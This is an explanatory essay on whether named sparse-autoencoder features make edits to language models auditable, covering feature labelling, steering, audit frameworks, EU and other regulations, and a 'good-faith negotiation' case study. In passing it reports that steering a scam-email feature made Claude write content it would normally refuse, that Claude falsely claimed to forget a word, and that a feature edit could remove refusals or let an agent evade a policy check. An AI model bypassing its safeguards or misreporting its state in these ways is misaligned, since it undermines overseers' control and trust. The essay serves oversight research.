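# Do named internal features make changes to AI models auditable?

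## How a feature is found, named and used to change a model

Feature editing changes the behaviour of a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, by strengthening or weakening a feature inside it. Developers can use it instead of retraining the model or rewording its instructions. A feature is a direction in the model's internal numbers that researchers can measure, describe in a few words and alter. The technique comes from mechanistic interpretability, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines as the study of a network's internal mechanisms in relation to its behaviour. Because a feature usually has a name, such as "sycophantic praise", a developer can record a change in words that an auditor or regulator can read. The names make a log of changes easier to read, but whether they show what a change did to the model is much harder to determine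 and depends on how the names arise.

### From activations to features

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token goes through a stack of layers, and each layer passes a long list of numbers, called activations, to the next. Activations differ from token to token, while the model's weights, the far larger set of numbers produced by training, stay the same for any text. A list of n numbers is a point in n-dimensional space, so activations can be described in terms of directions. Each layer adds its output to a running total called the residual stream, and most of the edits described below are applied to it.

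Some layers of a model consist of units called neurons, each of which outputs one number. A neuron that responds to only one thing is monosemantic, but many are polysemantic, meaning they respond to, or cause, several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in an image model that responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. Another, in a small language model, responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text, so no short name would fit it.

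The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction instead of its own neuron. In n dimensions, only n directions can be at right angles to one another, but the number that can be almost at right angles grows exponentially with n. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained very small networks to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were present most of the time, the network represented only the two most important. When each was absent 90% of the time, it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon. This arrangement causes interference, since one active feature now looks like faint activity in its neighbours. Superposition therefore works only if features are sparse, meaning rarely active.

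Researchers dispute how far this holds for large models. Bricken and colleagues themselves found that polysemantic neurons appear even without superposition. If a model has one on-off neuron and four equally likely cases, each with its own correct next token, the average prediction loss is about 0.8 when the neuron is active for one case and about 0.7 when it is active for two, so training favours a neuron that is active for two. In October 2026 Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, went further and called superposition the wrong explanation for the classic examples. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron "poles" in the open model Qwen3-32B (counting positive and negative activity separately) have one main job. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, responded with measurements on 23 open models. Larger models need a smaller share of their neurons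 for each token but a greater number, about twenty times as many in the largest Gemma 3 model as in the smallest. Developers may eventually name and edit neurons directly, and an auditor would then have to ask about named neurons all the questions raised below about named features.

To get features out of superposition, researchers train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small separate network that rewrites an activation vector x as a sum of a few features from a large set. Its first half, the encoder, computes a value for every feature i:

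fᵢ(x) = ReLU(eᵢ · x + bᵢ)

Here eᵢ is a list of learned weights, bᵢ is a learned offset, and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. A feature is active when its value is above zero. The second half, the decoder, rebuilds the activations from those values:

x̂ = c + f₁(x)·d₁ + f₂(x)·d₂ + …

Each dᵢ is the direction of one feature and c is a constant. Training adjusts all these numbers to minimise the average of

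loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ · Σᵢ fᵢ(x)·‖dᵢ‖

The first term penalises inaccurate rebuilding. The second penalises large values and many active features, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. The features are whatever directions make the sum both short and accurate, rather than concepts from a list someone supplied.

A toy example shows the trade-off. Suppose the activations consist of two numbers, x = (3.2, 4.1), and the SAE has three features with directions d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0, 1) and d₃ = (0.6, 0.8). The encoder uses the same directions as its weights, with offsets −5, −5 and −0.2, and c is zero. The three products are 3.2, 4.1 and 5.2. Adding the offsets gives −1.8, −0.9 and 5, and ReLU leaves 0, 0 and 5. The decoder returns 5·d₃ = (3, 4), which misses x by (0.2, 0.1). With λ = 0.1, the loss is 0.05 + 0.5 = 0.55. Setting the first two features to 3.2 and 4.1 instead would reconstruct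 x exactly but give a loss of 0.73, so training favors the single feature, even though its error of (0.2, 0.1) is a part of the model's state that no feature describes.

An SAE's dictionary is the full set of features it supplies for one place in a model. Bricken and colleagues built dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features for a single-layer model. Eight months later, in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) gave the first demonstration at scale by applying the method to Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model then in production. They trained three dictionaries of roughly 1, 4 and 34 million features on activations from the model's middle layer. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and the rebuilt activations accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the originals.

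Even the largest dictionary was incomplete. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of them. A developer can make a named edit only if the dictionary contains a feature for the concept.

### How a feature gets its label

Training an SAE yields numbered features without names. Developers then label the features with short descriptions in words. Because there are millions of features, they use language models for most of the labeling, which takes three steps.

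1. Run a large body of text through the model and the SAE, record the feature's value at every token, and keep the passages where it is highest.
2. Give those passages to a language model and ask for a short description of what they have in common.
3. Give a language model the description alone and have it predict the feature's values on new passages. The closer the predictions come to the real values, the better the description scores.

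Templeton and colleagues used another Anthropic model, Claude 3 Opus, both to write the descriptions and to make the predictions. Descriptions of 100 randomly chosen features scored significantly better on average than descriptions of 100 randomly chosen neurons. The example passages came from public text collections and included none of the dialogue-format text used to fine-tune Claude, so a description could easily leave out a feature's role in conversation. Templeton and colleagues compared the results to a helpful "variable name", which is a fair comparison because a variable's name need not describe it accurately.

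Newer scoring methods are more varied. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) gave a judge model descriptions of single neurons, and it distinguished passages that activated a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Random text is an easy comparison, because a description that is far too broad can still pass. The descriptions also passed a harder test, in which a model used them to write passages that activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

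Even with a good score, it can be unclear when a feature becomes active. Nearly all the strongest activations of Claude's Golden Gate Bridge feature are on references to the bridge, but weaker ones also occur for other San Francisco landmarks. Templeton and colleagues found it harder to measure the converse, whether a feature becomes active every time its concept appears. Many features have no label. The public dictionaries for Qwen 3.5 27B cover every layer, but according to *Forecasting With LLMs* (2026), only layer 31 has labels.

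All three steps establish which input texts make a feature active, but none examines how the feature affects the text the model then writes. Bricken and colleagues treated these as separate requirements: researchers should be able to interpret both when a feature is active and what its downstream effects are, and the two interpretations should agree. Templeton and colleagues point out that a feature could in principle respond reliably to something and have no function.

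*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that pushes the model towards the word "John". It does this in two unrelated settings, questions about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and questions about who wrote the last of the four Gospels. The automatic description of when the neuron activates doesn't mention the name, so readers can't learn of this effect from it.

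Editing widens this gap because an edit can put the model into states that ordinary text never produces. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) compared steering edits with the range of activations seen during observation. In the cases it evaluated, the median share of an edit that fell outside that range was close to 100%. Not all labels correctly describe the texts they were based on, and even those that do are at most predictions about what an edit will do.

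### Three ways to edit a feature

All three kinds of edit move the activations along the feature's direction d. The table continues the toy example, where x = (3.2, 4.1) and the third feature has the value f = 5.

| Edit | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Adding the feature at strength w = 2 | x' = x + w·d | (4.4, 5.7) |
| Fixing the feature at v = 10 | x' = x + (v − f)·d | (6.2, 8.1) |
| Removing the feature | x' = x − f·d | (0.2, 0.1) |

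Adding a feature with steering strength w changes the model's activations by the same amount on every token, regardless of the feature's existing value. A negative w weakens the feature. Fixing a feature, which papers call clamping, replaces its existing value with v, so the size of the change varies from token to token, and v sets the strength instead of w. Removing a feature means fixing it at zero.

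Two developers can describe an edit in the same words and do different arithmetic. Templeton and colleagues changed the feature's value in the SAE's reconstruction and then added back the reconstruction error. *Forecasting With LLMs* gives a formula that leaves the error out, so the toy case yields (6, 8) instead of (6.2, 8.1). With a dictionary that captures 65% of the variance, dropping the error is itself a considerable change, and the feature's label does not describe it.

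The effect of changing a feature depends on the strength of the change as well as its direction. Templeton and colleagues measured strength in multiples of the feature's highest value on the SAE's training data. When they fixed the Golden Gate Bridge feature at ten times that maximum, Claude began to identify itself as the bridge. Interesting effects typically required values outside the range seen in training, but values around a hundred times the maximum typically produced nonsense, such as one token repeated endlessly. Between these extremes, many features had effects that matched their labels. Strengthening a feature for errors in code made the model report an error in a correct program, and strengthening one for scam emails could make it write a scam email it would ordinarily refuse to write.

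Other effects were harder to predict from the label. When asked to "forget" a word, Claude normally claimed that it had. When Templeton and colleagues fixed a feature for "internal conflicts and dilemmas" at twice its maximum activation, Claude revealed the word and explained that it could not forget. Few people would expect a more truthful answer from a log entry reading "internal conflict, increased".

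Sun, Jun and colleagues (2026) report a larger case of the same kind in *No Matter Who You Are*. They looked for features that respond to whether a text addresses someone, and used them to change sycophancy, the tendency to flatter and agree. Adding one such feature to a chat version of Google's Gemma 2 raised its score for validating users' feelings from 0.50 to 0.81 on a set of moral-judgement questions. The corresponding edit to the version without chat training, which would have been recorded under much the same label, left the score at 0.04.

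### Temporary and permanent edits

The edits described so far happen while the model runs. A program intercepts the activations at one layer, changes them and lets the computation continue. The weights don't change, so switching the program off restores the model's original behavior.

A developer can also write an edit into the weights. Sun and colleagues did this to test whether their features mattered. For every weight matrix W that writes to the residual stream they computed

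W' = W − (W dᵀ) d

which subtracts whatever part of the matrix's output lies along d. After that, none of those matrices can write anything in that direction, and no extra program has to run. In most cases the altered models became worse at working out who was being addressed, which is evidence that the directions had a part in the task. Flovik, in *SALVE*, made permanent edits of adjustable strength to two image models, again using features from an autoencoder.

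The difference matters for record-keeping. A temporary edit is a separate instruction that specifies a feature number and a strength, so a system can log it and an operator can withdraw it. A permanent edit produces a new file of weights that doesn't include the feature's label, so the label is available only if someone recorded it separately.

### Why names appeal to developers

Developers have already offered users named features as a way to adjust models. Goodfire's *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders* announced a desktop interface for adjusting features of Llama-3-8B, but the company had retired the interface by February 2026. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) reports that steering a model with SAE features can outperform simpler methods.

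Feature edits are appealing for oversight because people can read a record of what changed. Ordinary retraining may shift billions of weights by small amounts, and a full list of those shifts would be accurate but useless to a human reader. A feature edit fits on one line: "Golden Gate Bridge, feature 34M/31164353, fixed at 10 times its maximum." An engineer with the same model and dictionary can repeat the edit from the feature number and strength. A compliance officer or regulator who couldn't interpret a matrix of weights can read the feature's name, ask who approved the change and object to it.

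## What accountability requires of a record

Anyone who can read the name of a change can question it, but to hold someone to account they must also work out whether the change broke a rule and who was responsible. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) defines accountability as the ability to determine these two things, and distinguishes it from auditability and auditing. A system is auditable if it produces, keeps and exposes enough trustworthy evidence for an auditor to reach a finding. Auditing is the work of reaching that finding by reconstructing events, checking them against policy and assigning responsibility. The paper covers AI agents, which are programs that act on someone's behalf, such as by sending emails or deleting files, but the same distinctions apply to developers who edit models.

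Assurance is narrower, because it attaches to a single claim, such as "this edit made the chatbot less flattering and changed nothing else". A regulator has assurance when confidence in the claim is justified by evidence that people other than its author can examine. Diakopoulos (2026) uses the word more loosely in *Auditing AI Behavior*, suggesting that "evaluation" or "assurance" may be a better name than "audit" for a product team's check of its own system, since conflicts of interest can compromise the results. Such a check gives a regulator assurance in the stricter sense only if the team hands over evidence that someone else can test.

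Transparency means that information is available. A company could publish every feature edit it makes, including the features' names, and still be impossible to audit because outsiders couldn't test the edits on the model. Another company could give one inspector access to its log and model under a confidentiality agreement, which would make it auditable but not transparent to the public. An explanation is an account of why a model produced some output or why a developer made some change. It can be persuasive but wrong, so an auditor has to check it too.

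Even a good audit does not hold anyone to account by itself because, as Diakopoulos argues, audits only produce information, which other people then have to understand and act on. The company under audit may contest that information, and a weak method makes it easier to contest. Feature names leave plenty of room for dispute. If a developer records "sycophantic praise, decreased" and customers then complain that the chatbot has become rude, the developer can reply that the label was only a rough description and that it made no promise about politeness.

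### What an auditor has to establish

Nian and colleagues write the result of an audit as five items:

V = (s, c, ν, r, σ)

Here s is the action under audit, c is its context, ν is the verdict (comply or violate), r is whoever or whatever was responsible, and σ is the record's protection against tampering. For a feature edit, s would be the edit, and c would be the model version and the events around the edit. r might be a chain from the engineer who chose the feature to the manager who approved it.

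Incomplete records can look complete. In one example, a log shows that an agent called a database but omits the query and the data that came back, so nobody can reconstruct the call. A log entry that names a feature but omits its steering strength is incomplete in the same way. In another example, a policy check blocks an agent's first email and the agent sends a modified version. If the log omits the blocked attempt, an auditor can't tell whether the agent followed the policy or evaded it. A developer who tries forty features and records only the one that passed a safety test leaves a similar gap.

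A missing field can also make a verdict impossible. Let F be the set of fields needed to decide policy π, and let L be the record. If even one field in F is absent from every entry that could bear on the policy, then

π(L) = ⊥

where ⊥ means "undecidable". Suppose a company forbids any edit that sets a feature above twice its highest value in training. If the log has no field for strength, an auditor can't decide whether any edit complied, and a thousand more entries in the same format wouldn't help.

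This result applies to what Nian and colleagues call structural policies, meaning rules, such as a limit on an edit's strength, that a machine can check from recorded fields. A rule that no edit may make the model less truthful is not structural, because even with every setting in the log, an auditor would have to run the model, or rely on someone who had, to check it. Nian and colleagues' framework concentrates on outward actions such as tool calls and approvals, and does not require auditors to recover every internal state of the model. A company could therefore meet all five conditions for its structural rules while its regulator did not know what a feature edit had done.

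One scale for protection against tampering runs from 0 to 3. At level 0, people can alter entries without detection. At level 1, they can add entries but not delete or reorder them. Level 2 links the entries with cryptographic hashes, short codes computed from their contents, so that altering one entry breaks the links after it. Level 3 adds digital signatures, which outsiders can verify without relying on the original system. A tool that intercepts agents' actions and writes signed records added a median delay of only 8.3 milliseconds. However, a signature on a feature edit would prove only that nobody had altered the label since the engineer signed it, not that the label was correct.

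### The same change by prompt, fine-tuning and feature edit

A developer who wants a support chatbot to flatter customers less can add "Do not praise the customer" to the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. The developer can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further, in this case on a few thousand conversations without flattery. A third option is to subtract a feature labelled "sycophantic praise" while the model runs.

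| Change | What a full record contains | What a reader learns from it | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The added sentence | The exact request, in ordinary words | Whether the model obeys, and what else changes |
| Fine-tuning | Training data, settings, old and new weights | The kind of example used, and the exact change in every weight | What the new weights do |
| Feature edit | Model, dictionary, feature number, formula, strength, label | The exact arithmetic, and a short description of the feature | Whether the description fits the effect |

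The prompt is the easiest of these to read, and it is an exact record of every word the developer added. But it only records a request, which the model may follow in most conversations and ignore in others. The model may also take the request so literally that it stops thanking customers for their patience.

If fine-tuning changes all 8 billion weights in a model, reading the changes at one per second would take about 250 years. The training conversations are easier to read and give a fair idea of what the developer intended, but their effect on the model depends on what it had already learned.

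A feature edit is meant to be as exact as a change of weights and as readable as a prompt, but the exact and readable parts of its record are separate. The feature number and strength specify the edit exactly, but they point to a long list of numbers in a dictionary that is no more readable than weights. The label is readable, but it only describes the change, whereas the words of a prompt are the change, and rewriting them alters what the model receives. If someone renamed the feature "courtesy", the log would read differently but the model would behave as before. What a regulator can learn from the name therefore depends on how well somebody matched it to the numbers.

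### The argument for named edits

The case that named edits give a regulator real assurance rests on six premises.

1. The record identifies exactly what the developer changed. Since developers can describe different arithmetic in the same words, an engineer with the same model must be able to repeat the edit from the record.
2. The label is true of the feature. "Sycophantic praise" must fit both the texts that make the feature active and the feature's effect on what the model writes.
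3. The feature is one whole concept. It must not respond to unrelated things as well, and other features that the developer left alone must not contain the rest of the concept.
4. The edit changes what the label names and little else. Reducing flattery should not also reduce accuracy or willingness to refuse dangerous requests.
5. An independent party can test all this, without having to accept the developer's account.
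6. The record ties the edit to a responsible person, a purpose and a standard. An auditor who has no standard to apply can describe an edit but can't find that it broke a rule.

These premises can support a weak conclusion or a strong one. The weak conclusion is that a log of named edits is easier to read and search than a log of weight changes. This requires premise 1, so that each name leads to a definite change, and a loose version of premise 2. Templeton and colleagues compared labels to variable names, and the comparison fits here. Programmers use variable names to find the right part of a program and then read the code to learn what it does, and they manage even when some of the names are poor. But if the names are too poor, searches miss relevant edits. An auditor who searched a log for "deception" would miss every edit to a deception feature labelled "storytelling".

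The strong conclusion is that the regulator knows from the record what the edit did. This requires premises 1 to 4 to be true, and also premise 5 if the regulator is to have better grounds than the developer's word. Holding someone accountable for the edit also requires premise 6. A competent engineering team can satisfy premises 1 and 6 by keeping good records. Premises 2, 3 and 4 depend on facts about the model and the dictionary, which better record-keeping can reveal but can't change.

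The strong conclusion needs all of these premises, so moderate error rates compound. If premises 2, 3 and 4 each held for 90% of edits, and failures were independent, all three would hold for 73%. In a log of 100 edits, about 27 would then be misleading in some way, and a reader could not tell which from the names. Failures may well cluster in the same features, which would raise the 73%, but the regulator would still need a way to find the misleading entries.

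Developers can measure what each named edit did and record the results. Good measurements would give a regulator much of the assurance expected under the strong conclusion, even if the label were poor. But developers can test a new prompt or a fine-tuned model in the same way, so that assurance would come mostly from the measurements rather than the name. A name is more than a convenience only if it helps a regulator predict behaviour that the tests did not cover. An accurate name might do that, which would be useful because nobody can test a chatbot on every conversation it will have.

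### What current rules require

None of the main rules on AI records mentions edits to a model's features or activations. They cover such edits, if at all, through general words such as "change" and "modification".

The European Union's AI Act has the most detailed requirements, and the strictest of them apply to high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed these requirements. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used in the sensitive areas listed in Annex III of the Act, which include employment and education, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the safety laws listed in Annex I. Most systems already on the market by then will be exempt unless their designs later change significantly. Whether the requirements apply to an older system could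 therefore depend on whether a feature edit counts as a significant design change.

Article 11 of the Act requires technical documentation that demonstrates compliance and gives authorities clear and comprehensive information for assessing it. The European Commission's *Annex IV* page lists the minimum contents, which include the main design choices and the reasons for them, "the relevance of the different parameters", foreseeable unintended outcomes, and relevant changes over the system's lifetime. Providers, the companies that develop a system or have it developed and put it on the market, must also include test reports dated and signed by the people responsible. A feature edit could fall under several of these headings. Recording only the feature's name and the strength of the edit would provide a small part of the required information, because unintended outcomes and test results concern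 the edit's effects.

According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, high-risk systems must be able to log events automatically over their lifetime, including events relevant to identifying risks or a "substantial modification". The article specifies minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, where logs must cover the times of use, the reference database, the input data that produced a match and the people who verified the result. Providers of other systems must work out which events are relevant.

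Current logging practice could easily miss a feature edit. According to *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, logs typically contain inputs, outputs, timestamps, tool calls, model versions and errors. The paper finds such logs inadequate because many failures arise from how people and AI systems divide and supervise work. Temporary feature edits raise a separate problem. They don't change the weights, so a developer may see no reason to issue a new version number, and the log would then show the same model version before and after the edit.

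The European Commission's *Article 14* page states that the people overseeing a high-risk system must be able to understand its limits, override its output, stop it, and interpret its output correctly, taking into account, for example, "the interpretation tools and methods available". Labelled features could serve as one of these tools, but the article covers the supervision of a system in use and does not require anyone to approve changes to its internals. It also warns of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. A reviewer who accepts labels written by a language model runs much the same risk.

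The rule on substantial modification comes closest to addressing what an edit did. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper by the Brussels think tank CERRE with input from Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, sets out the test. A change to a high-risk system already on the market is substantial if the original conformity assessment did not foresee it and it either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. The modified system then counts as new and needs a new assessment, and an outside company that made the change takes on the provider's duties. An entry reading "sycophantic praise, decreased" does not establish whether a recruitment system has become less accurate for older applicants, so a regulator applying this rule needs either the strong conclusion or test results.

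CERRE proposes that official guidance should list the kinds of change that may alter a system's risks. Its own list puts fine-tuning, distillation (training one model on another's outputs) and unlearning at the model level, system prompts and external tools at the system level, and filters and guardrails under safeguards. The list omits feature edits, which would be hard to classify because a temporary edit changes the model's computation without changing its weights, and an edit that suppresses a harmful feature is also a safeguard.

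The closest case in the paper is a personnel department that adjusts a recruitment system's scoring weights through the vendor's interface. The code and training data stay the same, but the risks may change. CERRE leaves open whether this is a substantial modification, since the answer depends partly on how much the provider's original assessment covered. A provider of a system with adjustable features could presumably test a range of strengths in advance and include that range in its assessment. In June 2026 the Commission was still preparing its guidelines on the subject.

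If an outside company becomes the provider, the European Union's July regulation gives it some help with testing. The original provider must supply technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give targeted technical access, unless it has clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. This partly satisfies premise 5, but the access is for the new provider, and independent auditors often have much less.

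General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, come under separate rules. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies such a model becomes its provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used in the original training. Subtracting a feature uses no training compute. Endal, Vcric and colleagues (2025), in *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act*, a guest post by compliance professionals, object that the threshold may miss modifications that use little compute but greatly change behaviour. They also point out that the Commission's guidelines treat the threshold as indicative, and that the underlying test is whether a change could substantially alter the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. A feature edit that removed a model's refusals might do this, but a company that checked only the threshold would conclude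 that it had nothing to report.

California's SB 53, enacted in 2025, requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. They must also publish a report before they deploy a new model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. Each developer decides what counts as a substantial modification and explains its criteria in the framework, so it could include feature edits or ignore them.

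In July, Friesen (2026) reported in *Your AI made a decision, and Canadian regulators want to know how* that Canadian banks and insurers had less than a year to show regulators how their AI makes decisions. The federal financial regulator's Guideline E-23, which takes effect in May 2027, covers every kind of model, from simple credit-scoring formulas to machine learning. Under it, the regulator expects institutions to keep an inventory of their models and manage each one's risks throughout its life, including when they modify it. A bank that steered a chatbot with named features would have to decide for itself whether each new setting was a modification and what evidence of its effects to keep.

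## A test case: the "good-faith negotiation" feature

A change-log entry for the "good-faith negotiation" feature would probably mislead a regulator, even though the name describes something people want from an AI agent and the feature's effect on behaviour seems to match it. The feature comes from a May 2025 experiment on three small open models: Google's Gemma-2B and Gemma 2 2B, and Meta's Llama 3 8B. In the headline result, steering Llama with this feature lowers the probability of defection in a simple game by 28 percentage points. A regulator who read this in a log would probably conclude that someone had strengthened good faith and that the model now betrayed its partner 28 points less often. The second conclusion is wrong, and the published numbers contradict one another on the first.

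### The game and the measurement

In a prisoner's dilemma, each of two players gains by defecting (betraying the other), but both do better if neither defects than if both do. In this version, the model and a partner each choose between two investment projects, "green" (cooperate) and "blue" (defect). If both choose green, each earns $5, and if both choose blue, each earns $3. If they choose differently, the one who chose blue earns $7 and the other earns nothing. Blue earns more in any single round whatever the partner does, but over repeated rounds a partner can retaliate, which gives both players a reason to cooperate.

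Each steering test used a prompt that explained the payoffs, listed the results of three earlier rounds, and stopped just before the colour of the model's fourth choice. The model did not play a full game. Each round has four possible outcomes, so there are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 possible histories. For each history, the author recorded the probability that the model's next word would be "blue", then averaged the 64 probabilities. In one example, Gemma-2B gave "green" a probability of 56% and "blue" 43% without steering.

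This measurement takes little compute and has no sampling noise, but it gives equal weight to every history, including ones a model would rarely reach in real play. It also leaves out how one choice affects the next. In a preliminary study, a larger model, Mixtral, chose round after round. Against a partner who always cooperated, it defected about 20% of the time in some games and about 80% in others, with the same prompt. A little randomness in how it picked words was enough to produce the difference, so an average over single words may poorly predict how a model plays a whole game.

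The author steered by adding features, and chose the strengths w for each model by trial and error so that the probabilities of "green" and "blue" still added up to nearly 100%. With some features, even slight steering failed this test, and the model produced a word unrelated to the game. For Gemma-2B, the strengths ranged from −10 to 8. Of the 16,384 features, the author tested the 2,339 that were active somewhere in the prompt, each with 64 histories and two directions of steering, for a total of 299,392 measurements.

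### What the 28 points compare

The headline figure is the difference between two steered versions of the model:

δ = P(blue | feature added) − P(blue | feature subtracted)

In the main text, Llama defects with an average probability of 47% when the feature is added and 75% when it is subtracted, so δ is −28 points. A developer would start from unsteered Llama, which defects with a probability of about 70%. From that baseline, adding the feature lowers the probability of defection by about 23 points, and subtracting it raises it by about 5.

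Comparing the two extremes is reasonable for a researcher who wants to know how far a feature can move a model, but it is wrong for a change log, because nobody deploys the subtracted version as the "before". The 28-point figure also describes the feature at only one pair of strengths. The author points out that very small values of w barely move the average. The results table gives each feature's number but not the strengths used.

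### Which direction is good faith?

The appendix reports the opposite result. A table and a list there give a defection probability of 75% when the feature is added and 47% when it is subtracted. The list then repeats the claim that the effect "aligns with our intuition", which would be true only of the numbers in the main text.

| Feature | Model | Unsteered | Feature added | Feature subtracted |
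|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good/bad faith, main text | Llama 3 8B | 70% | 47% | 75% |
| Good/bad faith, appendix | Llama 3 8B | 70% | 75% | 47% |
| Environment | Llama 3 8B | 70% | 42% | 95% |
| Blue | Llama 3 8B | 70% | 81% | 27% |
| Trust, main text | Gemma-2B | 55% | 47% | 50% |
| Trust, appendix | Gemma-2B | 55% | 50% | 47% |
| Sacrifice | Gemma-2B | 55% | 22% | 69% |

Swapped column headings can't explain the whole table. Adding the "blue" feature makes "blue" more likely, as it should, and the figures for "sacrifice" are the same in both places. Only "trust" is reversed in the same way as good faith. These may be copying errors. The appendix has at least one other error, a probability given as 4% in the table and 0.04% in the list.

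If the main text is right, a company that adds the feature cuts defection from 70% to 47%, but if the appendix is right, the same edit raises it to 75% and the company should have subtracted the feature instead. To find out which is right, an auditor would have to check the appendix's plot of defection against steering strength or repeat the edit.

Neuronpedia, a public website that displays features and their labels, describes the "good-faith negotiation" feature as "terms related to the concepts of good and bad faith in negotiations or agreements". GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, wrote that description. The experiment's author reports that the feature occurs in religious texts as well as business ones. Strengthening a feature that responds to both "good faith" and "bad faith" could push a model towards either. The feature's name leaves out "bad faith", so it implies a push towards good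 faith that the label doesn't support.

Neuronpedia also lists the words that the feature most directly promotes ("taste", "standing", "faith", "conscience" and "stead") and suppresses ("Good" and "goodness") in the model's output. All five promoted words commonly follow "good" in stock phrases, such as "in good standing" or "in good conscience", so the feature may help the model finish such phrases once it has written "good". The list covers only the feature's direct effect on the next word, and later layers could use the feature differently. Still, nothing in the list is a reason to expect more cooperation rather than less.

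### Names that predicted the wrong thing

Steering the "trust" feature moved defection by only 3 points, although the game is about whether to trust a partner. If names were a good guide to effects, this feature should have been among the most powerful. The author explains that it is not active on the game's prompt. But adding a feature changes the activations anyway, so the more informative finding is that the model's choice hardly depends on that direction. Both steered defection rates are also below Gemma-2B's usual 55%. Apparently a push in either direction can lower defection by several points, which makes it hard to attribute any small shift to what a feature means.

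In Llama, the "environment" feature had nearly twice the effect of "good faith". The defection rate differed by 53 points between adding and subtracting it, and adding it cut defection from 70% to 42%. In Gemma 2 2B, defection was 34% with a similar feature added and 84% with it subtracted. The author rates both features as monosemantic. On these figures, an engineer who wanted a more cooperative agent would do better with "environment" than with "good faith", but a compliance officer would probably not guess that purpose from an entry reading "environment, increased".

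The author measured thousands of features before picking out notable ones, many of which had a large effect. With that many features, a few will have both a suitable name and a suitable effect by luck. In a stricter test, the author would choose the names and predict the direction of each effect before measuring any of them. Most people would have chosen "trust" and "good faith", but one did almost nothing, and the published account reports opposite effects for the other.

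### The case for a single meaning and wider use

The author calls good faith perhaps the most promising feature found for future alignment work, and suggests that steering with it may generalise beyond the game. The author gives four reasons: the feature is monosemantic, its meaning is relevant to human values, its effect is substantial and matches intuition, and, for each history, defection changes almost monotonically as the steering strength increases.

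The evidence that the feature has a single meaning comes from the texts that activate it most strongly and from a histogram of its activation values. Bricken and colleagues suggested the histogram as a test. A feature with one meaning tends to have a second peak at high values, made up of clear instances of its concept, while the counts for a polysemantic feature tail off. The counts for the "sacrifice" feature tail off, and it responds to descriptions of sacrifice, hope and victims, and to sentences opposing violence.

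Both kinds of evidence, like labels, concern the texts a feature responds to rather than its effects. In the author's own results, the polysemantic "sacrifice" feature changed defection by 47 points and the monosemantic "trust" feature by 3, so having a single meaning does not guarantee a larger effect. The argument for preferring monosemantic features is that a feature with several meanings is more likely to introduce an unexpected one. That is sensible, but the experiment measured only a single word, so it could not have detected an unexpected concept anywhere else.

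The steady response to steering strength is better evidence. It makes coincidence less likely and means an operator could adjust the edit predictably within the tested range. The author infers from it that the model associates one project with good faith and the other with bad faith. But the direction may just favour one colour word over the other. Green stood for cooperation in both prompts, so the two explanations predict the same numbers. Swapping the colours would distinguish them, because the feature should then favour "blue" if it concerns good faith and "green" if it only favours a word.

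The author hypothesizes that the feature could be used more widely, including in software on people's devices and in robots. The experiment does not test this, and its game involves no negotiation because the players never talk to each other.

### A larger model with better records

More recently, in *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations*, Fan, Murugan and colleagues (2026) steered Llama-3.3-70B, a model nearly nine times the size of Llama 3 8B, and kept fuller records. They used features from a dictionary made by Goodfire, which had used Anthropic's Claude to write the labels. They chose features by reading the labels and looking at example texts, then measured the effects on four tasks, which is closer to the stricter test.

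In the first task, 40 simulated agents chose between a guaranteed 50 tokens and a 50% chance of winning a prize that varied in size. Someone indifferent to risk would switch to the gamble at a prize of 100. Without steering, the agents switched at about 125, so they were somewhat cautious. Fan and colleagues then strengthened two features, "Willing to take risks or make sacrifices for a goal" and "Executing potentially risky operations that require caution". The agents now switched at about 65 to 70 tokens. With weaker steering, the switch was more gradual and began at about 75. The effect of instructions in the prompt was much harder to control. Telling agents to be "barely" risky had no effect, while telling them to be "slightly" risky made them gamble for prizes of 20 to 25 tokens, less than the guaranteed 50.

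So the labels predicted the direction correctly, and the edit allowed finer adjustment than these prompts did. But the second label mentions caution as well as risk, so a reader could have expected it to make the agents more careful. Because the researchers strengthened both features together, the result doesn't show how much each contributed.

To test altruism, they used the ultimatum game, in which one player offers a share of 100 tokens and the other either accepts it or leaves both with nothing. They strengthened the feature labeled "Altruistic and selfless behavior or intentions" in the responding player and counted acceptance of low offers as altruism. But a purely selfish player would also accept any offer above zero, so more acceptances would be as consistent with selfishness as with altruism.

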